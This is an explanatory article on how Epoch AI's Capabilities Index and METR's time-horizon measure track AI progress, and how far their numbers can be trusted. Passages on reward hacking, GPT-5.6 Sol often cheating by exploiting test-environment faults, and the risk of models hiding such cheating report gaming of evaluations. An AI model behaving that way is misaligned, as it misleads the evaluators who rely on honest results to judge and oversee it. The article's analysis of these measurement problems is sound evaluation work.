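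The paper also tested whether the index could have forecast progress. A straight line fitted to the best models up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. The paper chose that date to make the test hard, because OpenAI released its first reasoning models that month and every later record in the data came from a reasoning model. The small error is encouraging, but it comes from only one forecast.

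Epoch's estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year also comes from this paper, and it is less reliable than the other results. The calculation depends on how much capability a model gains from extra compute alone. The paper had enough data to measure this in only three model families, all Meta's Llama models. The first two families gave reductions of about fivefold and fourfold a year, but Llama 3.1 gave twentyfold, and the paper found no explanation for the difference. The paper's full range of estimates runs from no reduction to fiftyfold a year.

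### An alarm for sudden acceleration

If AI systems began to speed up AI research, the index might rise more steeply. The paper's method fits two joined straight lines to the best models' scores over time, letting the software choose where they meet, and flags an acceleration if the second line is steep enough compared with the first.

Real data contain too few accelerations to test how quickly the method detects them, so the paper simulated models and benchmarks, doubled the rate of progress at a chosen date, and measured how long the method took to detect the change. With realistic noise, it took two to three months. Noise affected detection time more than any other factor. Going from half the realistic amount to four times that amount made detection take about four times as long.

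But the method also raised an alarm in 38% of simulations in which nothing had changed. If there is a one-in-five chance that progress has doubled in speed, and the method always detects a doubling, an alarm would be right only about 40% of the time. The paper therefore recommends treating an alarm as a reason to look for other evidence.

On real data, the method found that progress had sped up 1.95 times in April 2024, just short of the paper's threshold of two.

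### The trend since 2024

Epoch AI later repeated the analysis on the ECI scale with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year until 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year after that. The 90% ranges are 6 to 11 points for the earlier rate and 13 to 18 for the later one, and the later rate was probably between 1.3 and 3.1 times the earlier one. The date of the change is uncertain and could be anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024.

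Only 17 of the 149 models set a record, and the result depends entirely on them. When Epoch resampled these records 2,000 times, two lines fit better than one line in 80 to 90% of the resamples, depending on how heavily Epoch penalised the extra complexity. That is fairly good evidence of a change in pace, but Epoch did not compare the two lines with a smooth curve.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of trend to early data and checked how well each predicted the next six months. For the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data can't show whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up.

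In September 2026, Epoch AI put the rates at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models. The scores behind the lower figure rose very unevenly. The best non-reasoning score rose by only 1.4 points in the thirteen months from GPT-4 to an updated GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, then by 10 points in the next eleven months, to GPT-4.5. GPT-4's own score is uncertain by several points either way, so the early progress may not have been that slow. Still, progress in non-reasoning models also seems to have sped up, and before the first reasoning model came out. Something other than reasoning may have contributed, such as better data or post-training, or the scale may be stretched in that range.

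The latest record score is above the trend. Mantell and Stewart report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026. By 17 November, Epoch AI ranked it and GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models. Epoch's September trend line gives about 168 for early November, with a 90% range from 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of the trend and at the top of the range. But Epoch drew that line using scores from the old method, so the change of method could account for part of the difference.

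### Models that are good at some things and bad at others

A single capability score can't show that a model is excellent at programming but poor at reading maps. The original paper found such uneven abilities by checking where its predictions failed. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability score predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

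An earlier Epoch analysis, which the paper cites, found that two underlying dimensions explained most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first was roughly what the ECI measures. The second was "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics that is common in Anthropic's models.

Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, on the same scale as the general one. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160. The separate indices help with specialised models, which can get a low general score despite being very good in their own field.

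A more ambitious alternative scores each model on four abilities instead of one, and gives each benchmark four weights for how much it depends on each. The fitted abilities correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long tasks with tools, and older question-and-answer tests. This is more realistic, especially for comparing AI with people. Most people find ARC-AGI easy and graduate science questions nearly impossible, while the reverse is true of many models, so no single scale can rank both groups correctly on both tests.

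However, estimating four abilities requires much more data. Most models have results on only a small share of the benchmarks, and very different combinations of abilities can explain those results equally well. The same software can give different estimates from one run to the next unless the analyst adds assumptions, such as that a new release in a family is usually better than the last. Almost no recent results exist for the older question-and-answer tests, so estimates of current models' ability in that area are largely guesswork.

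A single dimension is probably the better choice for tracking the frontier over several years, since the strongest models tend to improve on most benchmarks at once. But the general score is a poor guide to whether a particular model could do a given job or cause a given kind of harm. Even the two models at the top of the index fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee.

### Which benchmarks go in

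An index built from mathematics and programming tests will mostly measure mathematics and programming. Epoch looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated, but it can only use those that researchers have built and run on many models. These tend to be tests that a computer can mark.

Developers find it easiest to train models on problems whose answers are easy to check, because reinforcement learning needs a quick way to score each attempt. Epoch found an acceleration mostly on measures of mathematics and programming, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

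WeirdML was the only measure on which progress did not speed up, and a single straight line fitted its results best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. This is some evidence that the acceleration was limited to certain kinds of work, but it isn't strong, because only about twelve months of WeirdML results predate reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

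The mix of benchmarks also changes over time, as harder tests replace saturated ones. If most of the new tests reward long chains of reasoning, reasoning models will gain more on the index than they would have on the old mix. The ECI, the mathematics index and METR's time horizon could all have this bias, so their agreement about 2024 is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent measurements would be.

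Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence on the scale, even though the questions would be the same. New benchmarks tend at first to look harder than they are, because few models have done well on them. Developers sometimes choose which results to publish, and Epoch tries to offset this with its own tests and with independent leaderboards.

### Whether equal steps are equal

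Claims such as "nearly twice as fast" require an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, on which a ten-point difference means the same amount everywhere. A correct ranking of the models isn't enough, just as the finishing order of a race doesn't show whether first and second place were a second or an hour apart.

Epoch says that the ECI is linear, so that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. In one sense this is true, because ten extra points multiply a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, whatever level it starts from. That factor is about 8 on a benchmark with a slope of 0.21 and about 2.2 on one with a slope of 0.08.

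But those equal steps come from Epoch's choice of the logistic curve. An analyst could stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others while keeping the models in the same order, then adjust the benchmark curves to match. The new scale would predict exactly the same scores. The logistic version is simpler because every benchmark has a curve of the same shape. That simplicity would be a strong argument for it if real benchmarks followed the shape precisely, but they follow it only roughly. Guessing raises the bottom of some curves, and faulty questions lower the top of others.

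The same progress can look linear or exponential depending on the scale. The ECI and the time horizon are related in a similar way to earthquake magnitude and energy. Each extra point of magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so a steady rise in magnitude is an exponential rise in energy. At five ECI points per doubling of the time horizon, a gain of 8.3 points a year means that the horizon grows about threefold a year, and 15.5 points means almost ninefold. Both scales are valid, and benchmark data can't show which is closer to underlying capability.

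The change of pace in 2024 is open to the same doubt. If the ECI gave nearly twice as many points above 128 as below it for the same real improvement, steady progress would appear to accelerate just as the best models passed 128, in the spring of 2024. Errors in the estimated slopes could have this effect. A model that goes from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI gains about 10 points if the slope is 0.21, but it would gain about 15 if Epoch had estimated the slope at 0.14. If Epoch's slopes for the newer benchmarks were generally a third too low, as in this example, the ECI would overstate recent progress by half.

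There is no direct evidence that the slopes are wrong in this way, and a distortion would have to be large to explain the whole acceleration. Still, the doubt is serious enough that it is safer to conclude only that models have improved faster since about 2024 on the kinds of test that go into the index. The ECI alone can't establish the much stronger claim that their general capability has grown at nearly twice the earlier rate.

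The index can be used to estimate how many months one model lags behind another even if its steps are unequal, because the lag depends only on the order of the models and their release dates. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 when it came out in July 2026. The first model in Epoch AI's data to score higher was GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March, so Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind. Kimi K3's 90% range makes the lag roughly three to seven months. The true gap could be longer if Moonshot tuned its model to the benchmarks, which Epoch thinks is more common among developers that let anyone download their models.

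## Measuring capability by the length of tasks

METR's time horizon measures capability in a familiar unit, hours of human work, whereas an ECI score has meaning only in relation to other models' scores. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time, where a task's length is how long it takes a human expert. To estimate this, METR times people on a set of tasks, has each model try the same tasks several times, and fits a curve to the results.

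### The tasks and the people who timed them

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks from three sets. The shortest are 66 Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. In one, the model must pick the shell script from a list of four files. METR wrote this set to measure models from before 2023, which were too weak for longer tasks.

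Another 97 tasks come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. Another, which takes just under an hour, is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, after working out the conversion rules from examples. The remaining seven tasks come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that METR rates at eight hours each.

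METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally got the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asked them to work as fast as they could. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total.

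A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took when they succeeded. If one expert takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, whereas the ordinary average is 5. The geometric mean suits a scale on which going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty, and one very slow attempt distorts it less than it distorts the ordinary average. Failed attempts don't count, and people succeeded in only 286 of their 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. For 21 HCAST tasks, METR's researchers had no human times and estimated the length themselves.

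### Running the models

METR gives each model a scaffold, adjusts the set-up on a small group of practice tasks, and then runs the model on a separate, larger group. In the 2025 paper, each model attempted each task about eight times. METR now runs six attempts per task. In each attempt, the model works through many steps until it finishes or reaches a limit on tokens or time. A program then scores the result.

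METR sets a pass mark for tasks with a numerical score, because the later calculation treats each run as either a success or a failure. On an RE-Bench task, the pass mark is the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours. METR's staff also check for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing the work. They re-score those runs where necessary.

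All this takes at least one to two weeks per model, and METR doesn't have the staff to measure every release. METR publishes its estimates on a web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models METR had not measured. METR warns readers there not to treat the results as a complete record of the most capable models.

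### Fitting the curve

For each model, METR fits the equation

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

where p is the probability of success, t is the task's length in human time, and σ is the logistic function that the ECI also uses. The software chooses h and β to match the model's successes and failures as closely as possible. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

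Some tasks are close variants of each other, so METR gives each task a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. Nine variants of the same task therefore count as much as three unrelated tasks.

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, whereas the ECI infers a benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores. Using human time gives the time horizon a natural unit, but assumes that every doubling of that time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although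 both are tenfold increases.

The same curve gives the horizon at other success rates. A probability of 80% means that success is four times as likely as failure, so β(log h − log t) must equal log 4. Solving for t gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, makes a good example. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its 50% horizon as about 12 hours, and METR's figure for its 80% horizon is about 70 minutes. Twelve hours is 720 minutes, about 10.3 times as long as 70 minutes. With natural logarithms,

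β = ln 4 / ln 10.3 ≈ 1.386 / 2.332 ≈ 0.59

Putting h and β back into the equation gives the model's predicted success at any length:

| Length of task for a human expert | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 93% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% |

This curve is unusually flat. In the 2025 paper, models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1. When the curve is flat, small changes in a model's results change its 50% horizon a lot. If Opus 4.6's success rate on 12-hour tasks were 55% instead of 50%, and β stayed the same, its horizon would be almost 17 hours. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally.

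The formula would put the model's 99% horizon at about 20 seconds, but METR doesn't publish horizons at that level. Measuring one properly would take many more very short tasks. The result would also be very sensitive to faulty tasks, since even a perfect model couldn't score 99% if one task in fifty were impossible to pass.

### What a twelve-hour horizon means

The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the model can run by itself or how long it takes to finish. When AI agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they can often write a program in one go and have less to look up.

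A task also has to be a single piece of work that people couldn't easily divide among themselves. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems counts as a thousand one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's typical example of a long task is repairing a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

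A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can be much more reliable on some of those tasks than on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 failed a task once, it would therefore often fail again on a second attempt.

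If a model had a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work, and tasks of the same length were equally hard, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6, it is about a tenth. A likely reason is that some fairly short tasks need something the model can't do, while some very long ones happen to suit it.

The human times also come from people who had never seen the task. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix the same problems in METR's own software. The AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. An experienced member of the team might do it in 20 minutes.

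METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, which involve other people and goals that no program can score. An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do a day's work in every profession. It doesn't even guarantee a day of acceptable programming, because maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests.

### From seven months to four

According to Kwa and colleagues, the horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, which is nearly twelve doublings in a little over six years. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of all the frontier models' horizons gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval from 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon grew at nearly the same rate, doubling every 204 days.

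To find out what had improved, Kwa and colleagues read a sample of 31 failures by a late 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its failures. o1 did this in only two, but gave up too early in 16. The two samples aren't quite comparable, because o1 could do more of the tasks and so failed on harder ones. Still, being able to recover from mistakes should help most on long tasks, where there are more chances to make them.

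The paper expressed more confidence in the trend than in any single horizon. If the task set contains too many easy 2-hour tasks, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the trend hardly changes. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tried several ways of accounting for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case, although individual horizons changed much more.

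By the end of 2025, METR was short of tasks that the best models couldn't do. In January 2026 it introduced a revised set, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), and the original set became known as TH1. METR added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which brought the set to 228 tasks. Most of the changes and removals dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that were easy to reward-hack. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31.

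The additional long tasks in TH1.1 made the estimates for strong models more precise. Claude Opus 4.5's estimated horizon rose from 289 minutes under TH1 to 320 minutes under TH1.1, while the upper end of its confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

The trend since 2023 became steeper, even though the models were largely the same:

| Task set and period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
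|---|---|---|
| TH1, 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days (6.8 months) | 3.4 times |
| TH1, since 2023 | 165 days (5.4 months) | 4.6 times |
| TH1.1, since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 6.9 times |
| TH1, since 2024 | 109 days (3.6 months) | 10 times |
| TH1.1, since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) | 17 times |

The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of old models and raised those of recent ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty from the old ones, which it had chosen without rigid criteria. So the slope changes little when analysts recalculate it from the same tasks using a different method, but it is less stable when the tasks change.

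The starting date makes an even bigger difference. TH1.1 gives sevenfold growth per year since 2023 and seventeenfold since 2024, though the two estimates share much of their data. A later start leaves fewer models to fit, and only 11 models in TH1.1 were the best available when they came out. Measured over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time is about 196 days with either set, but METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so both calculations use the same old figures for the early years.

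### A working week

Within a few months, the best models were too capable for TH1.1 to measure well. Its replacement, TH2, appeared on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* as part of a wider set of tests, run on public models and chosen for their relevance to whether AI is speeding up AI research.

TH2 adds more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays The Information's account of the main results, which are that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about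 a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

These figures are secondhand and rounded, but they fit the earlier ones well. GPT-6 Astra came out about seven months after Opus 4.6. Seven months of growth from 12 hours would give 24 hours if the horizon doubled every seven months, 37 hours at TH1.1's rate since 2023, and 46 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours. Opus 4.6's horizon is too uncertain, and the task sets are too different, to tell which of the two faster rates is right, but the comparison is evidence against a return to the old seven-month pace.

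It is much less clear whether progress has sped up further. The new doubling time of 3.6 months looks more like the continuation of a fast trend that began around 2024. The doubling time since 2024 was already 3.6 months under TH1 and 2.9 months under TH1.1. Newsroom America and Faisal both describe the original plot as showing a doubling about every four months, which would make the new figure a slight acceleration. But the original headline figure was seven months, and four months described only the most recent part of the plot.

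### Other kinds of work

All the horizons described so far are for software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) addressed what METR considered an important limitation of the first paper by trying the same calculation on other benchmarks with some evidence of how long people take. It found similar exponential growth in other fields, but horizons of very different lengths.

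Models' horizons on science questions and competition mathematics were about as long as on software tasks. Their horizons on tasks that involve operating a computer through its graphical interface were up to about a hundred times shorter. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

If two fields improve at the same rate, the weaker one trails the stronger by a fixed amount of time. A hundredfold gap is between six and seven doublings, so the weaker field would reach the stronger field's present level in a little over two years at four months per doubling, or almost four years at seven. Models could therefore do a programmer's job well years before they can do an office clerk's, even with rapid progress in both fields. This assumes that the rates stay similar, and the 2025 data covered a short period in most fields.

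Even within programming, the rate depends on how people estimate task length. Kwa and colleagues calculated horizons from SWE-bench Verified and got a doubling time of around 70 days, about half the 143 days that METR's tasks gave for models from 2024. SWE-bench's human times are estimates for an engineer who already knows the code, which may be especially short for the easier problems. Weak models that solve only the easy problems would then seem to have very short horizons, and progress from them to stronger models would look faster than it was.

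### Tasks that need judgment

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty, limited resources, and an environment that changes while the agent works. Among tasks of the same length, models succeeded less often on the messier ones. They improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks, which is some evidence that the trend holds for messier work. But a program could score every task in the study, so the finding may not extend to work that can't be scored automatically.

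Many important research decisions have no such check. A scientist choosing what to work on next may not learn for years whether the choice was good. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to such decisions, so a time horizon based only on checkable tasks could grow very quickly while models improve slowly at deciding what is worth doing.

METR's November study included tasks meant to test this. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers, who do this work themselves, graded the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

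The evaluation designs are nevertheless improving. Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier models were "clearly below the bar". The bar must be lower than producing something METR would use. Two ratings a year apart show the direction of change but don't provide a doubling time to compare with 3.6 months.

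Such tasks don't fit easily into the time-horizon method. Fitting the curve requires scoring each attempt as a success or failure, but expert graders may disagree about whether an evaluation design is good enough. It also requires a human completion time that reflects the task's difficulty. Two researchers could each spend ten hours on a design, with one producing an excellent idea and the other a useless one, and another ten hours might not help the second. Matt Putz, one of the study's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

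Evidence from inside companies also suggests a large gap between METR's tasks and ordinary work. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign them than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original set. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) inferred METR horizons from models' ECI scores and found that, at 80% success, they were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the horizon on Google's.

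Those ratios compare inferred horizons with company data, so they don't show how wrong METR's own measurements are. An employee's request may also depend on knowledge the model never received, or may be impossible, which METR tries to rule out when it selects tasks. But a gap of that size isn't surprising given the cross-domain study, and it is a good reason not to read a 40-hour horizon as a week of an employee's work.

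## How far the time-horizon numbers can be trusted

METR has published two different 50% time horizons for Claude Opus 4.6. The first, published on 20 February 2026, was 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. Eleven days later, METR corrected a mistake in its calculation, and the estimate fell to 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the corrected interval runs from two thirds of a working day to more than eight working days.

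METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, about 17 hours, has the same problem. METR reported it only as "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

### Too few long tasks

Both estimates come from TH1.1. Only five of its 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, and none would take longer than 30 hours. METR had to estimate the human time for most tasks of eight hours or more.

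METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of error than anything in its statistics. To calculate a confidence interval, its software draws a random sample of task families, allowing repeats, then samples tasks from each family and runs from the attempts at each task, and refits the curve. It does this many times and reports the range that contains 95% of the results.

For a very capable model, those results depend on a few failures. Cotra counts 19 tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and never solved the other five. A random sample that misses most of those five gives an extremely long horizon. Any horizon above 30 hours is also an extrapolation, because METR had no tasks that long.

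Running a model more times on the same tasks adds little information. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if attempts at a task were independent, models would get the same result every time on about 60% of tasks, but they actually did so on 83%. Eight attempts at each of five long tasks therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each of forty.

Intervals used to be narrower, about a factor of two in each direction. In a January note on the method's limitations (METR, 2026), one of the original paper's main authors admitted having no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The estimate at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because all the models attempt the same tasks, but the note's author still sees little sense in caring whether a new model beats the previous record by 10% or 20%.

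The top of Mythos Preview's interval is 6.5 times the bottom, compared with about 12 times for Opus 4.6. The narrower interval doesn't make the Mythos estimate more trustworthy, because resampling draws only on the tasks METR already has.

### The shape of the curve

The mistake that METR corrected in March was a penalty on steep curves. Statisticians often add such a penalty, called regularization, to stop a fit from producing extreme values. METR's software was choosing each model's horizon and its slope, β, to maximize

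10 × (log-likelihood of the results) − β²

and the second term made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model passes most of the tasks in the set, so most of the data are at lengths below its 50% horizon. Flattening a curve through those data pushes the point where it crosses 50% further out. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on those of earlier models.

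Even a moderate change in the fitted slope greatly changes the 50% horizon. Opus 4.6's slope is 0.59, which puts its 50% horizon at 12 hours. With a slope of 0.8, which is nearer to those of earlier models, the same 80% success rate on 70-minute tasks would put it at 6.6 hours.

The slope is also very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. If the curve gives a model a 99.9% chance of completing a task that takes a person a few seconds, and the model fails, the failure adds ln(0.001), or −6.9, to the log-likelihood. This is ten times as much as a failure on a task with even odds. A flatter curve reduces this penalty, so the fitted curve comes out flatter.

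METR demonstrated the effect by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded every time on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Although the changed results were strictly better, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

METR also tried eleven other ways of fitting the results. One of them gives every model at least a 0.5% chance of failing, however easy the task. The reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. To compare the methods, METR left out one family of tasks at a time and checked how well each method predicted the missing results. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted them best, which suggests METR doesn't have enough data to estimate a separate slope for each one.

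Nguyen and Fithian got even better predictions by letting difficulty rise unevenly with human time. Their changes matter most for older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest models, their curves are almost the same as the shared-slope curve.

The 80% horizons are probably less reliable than the 50% ones. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit both ends of the range separately. METR agrees in its January note that a more flexible curve would be better, and says it didn't use one partly because the 80% horizon was something of an afterthought. Moss (2026) argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that the 80% horizons are wrong by a factor of ten.

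### Tasks that anyone can read

About 15% of TH1.1's tasks are public, with published solutions. A developer could train on them, although METR asks developers not to. METR therefore recalculated the horizons from the private tasks alone. Most rose or fell by no more than 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

The obvious suspicion is contamination, because nearly all of the drop came from TH1.1's five RE-Bench problems, which are all public. On one of them, Opus 4.5 failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. On two others, the success rate rose from 25% to 86% and from 25% to 100%.

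Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The problems involve making something run faster or score higher, and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at that kind of work. METR thinks the scores are legitimate and that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can change the result. This seems the more likely explanation, but the model's horizon is still uncertain, because using only private tasks from the start would also have been reasonable.

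### How long the tasks take people

The human times are rough as well. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length. Estimates made without a successful human attempt are slightly less accurate, with 80% within a factor of four. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the task lengths are such estimates.

Random errors of this kind don't cancel out among the tasks with the longest listed times. Some of those tasks rank that high because METR overestimated how long they take. On average, the tasks at the top are therefore shorter than listed, and a model that can do them gets too much credit.

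METR first tried a crude correction, treating every task longer than eight hours as taking exactly eight. This lowered recent models' horizons by 10 to 15%, but some were still above eight hours, so gross overestimates of a few tasks' lengths can't fully explain the high figures.

Its second method was to add more random noise to the task lengths, see how much the horizons rose, and extrapolate back to estimate what they would be with no noise. The table shows the results for Opus 4.6 with four of the curves.

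| Curve | All tasks | All tasks, adjusted for noise | Private tasks, adjusted for noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's standard logistic curve | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Same slope for every model | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | 5.6 hours |
| At least a 0.5% chance of failure | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 5.2 hours |
| Weibull curve, from survival statistics | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 5.2 hours |

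The four curves differ much less after the adjustment, which is some evidence for it. But the method extrapolates beyond any data, and METR can't rule out any correction between zero and 60%. For models before Opus 4.5, the noise made little difference to the 50% horizon.

Nearly all of these corrections lower the 12-hour estimate, but counting the failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise it. Someone who gives up after six hours would have needed more than six hours to finish, and a statistician can use that information. ErnestScribbler did so in an independent reanalysis published on 29 November 2026 and found that horizons rose by 28 to 47%. METR excludes these attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the task.

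The reanalysis also tested what happens if the human times are all wrong in the same direction, since METR might have hired people who were faster or slower than typical experts. An error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so the horizon for Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. Random uncertainty in the human times matters much less, widening the confidence intervals by only 14%.

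ErnestScribbler is a pseudonym, and AI wrote almost all of the code for the reanalysis. However, the code is public, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which fits METR's view that the trend is more reliable than the individual horizons.

### When a model cheats

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and could not settle on a time horizon. The model often cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task ruled out. METR detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested using the same basic scaffold.

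METR usually counts cheating attempts as failures, which here gave a time horizon in line with other recent models. Counting them as successes put the horizon far beyond anything METR's tasks can measure. Excluding them gave a third estimate, with huge uncertainty because no data remained for several of the long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

No rule for counting attempts in which a model cheats is clearly right. The usual rule counts them as failures, which can underestimate the model's ability because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. How often a model cheats also depends partly on the wording of the instructions. The rule applies only to cheating that reviewers catch. Undetected cheating counts as success, so if models become better at hiding it, their measured horizons will rise even if their abilities don't.

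METR still had to assess GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities, so it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model wasn't significantly beyond the best existing models. This was a sensible way to make a safety judgement, but the assessment can't be used as evidence that the trend has continued, because METR based it partly on that trend.

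OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve the report before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

### The critics' case

Critics mainly object to METR's choice of tasks. In *How to game the METR plot* (2025), the blogger shash42 points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for the best models of the time. Most were machine-learning problems or cybersecurity contests. OpenAI has said that it works on these skills in its Codex coding models, and any developer could buy or create similar tasks for training. Solving one or two more of the 14 would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon.

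shash42 doesn't accuse companies of doing this to improve their position on METR's chart. They have commercial reasons to train on such work, and this is enough to make METR's tasks unrepresentative of everything else.

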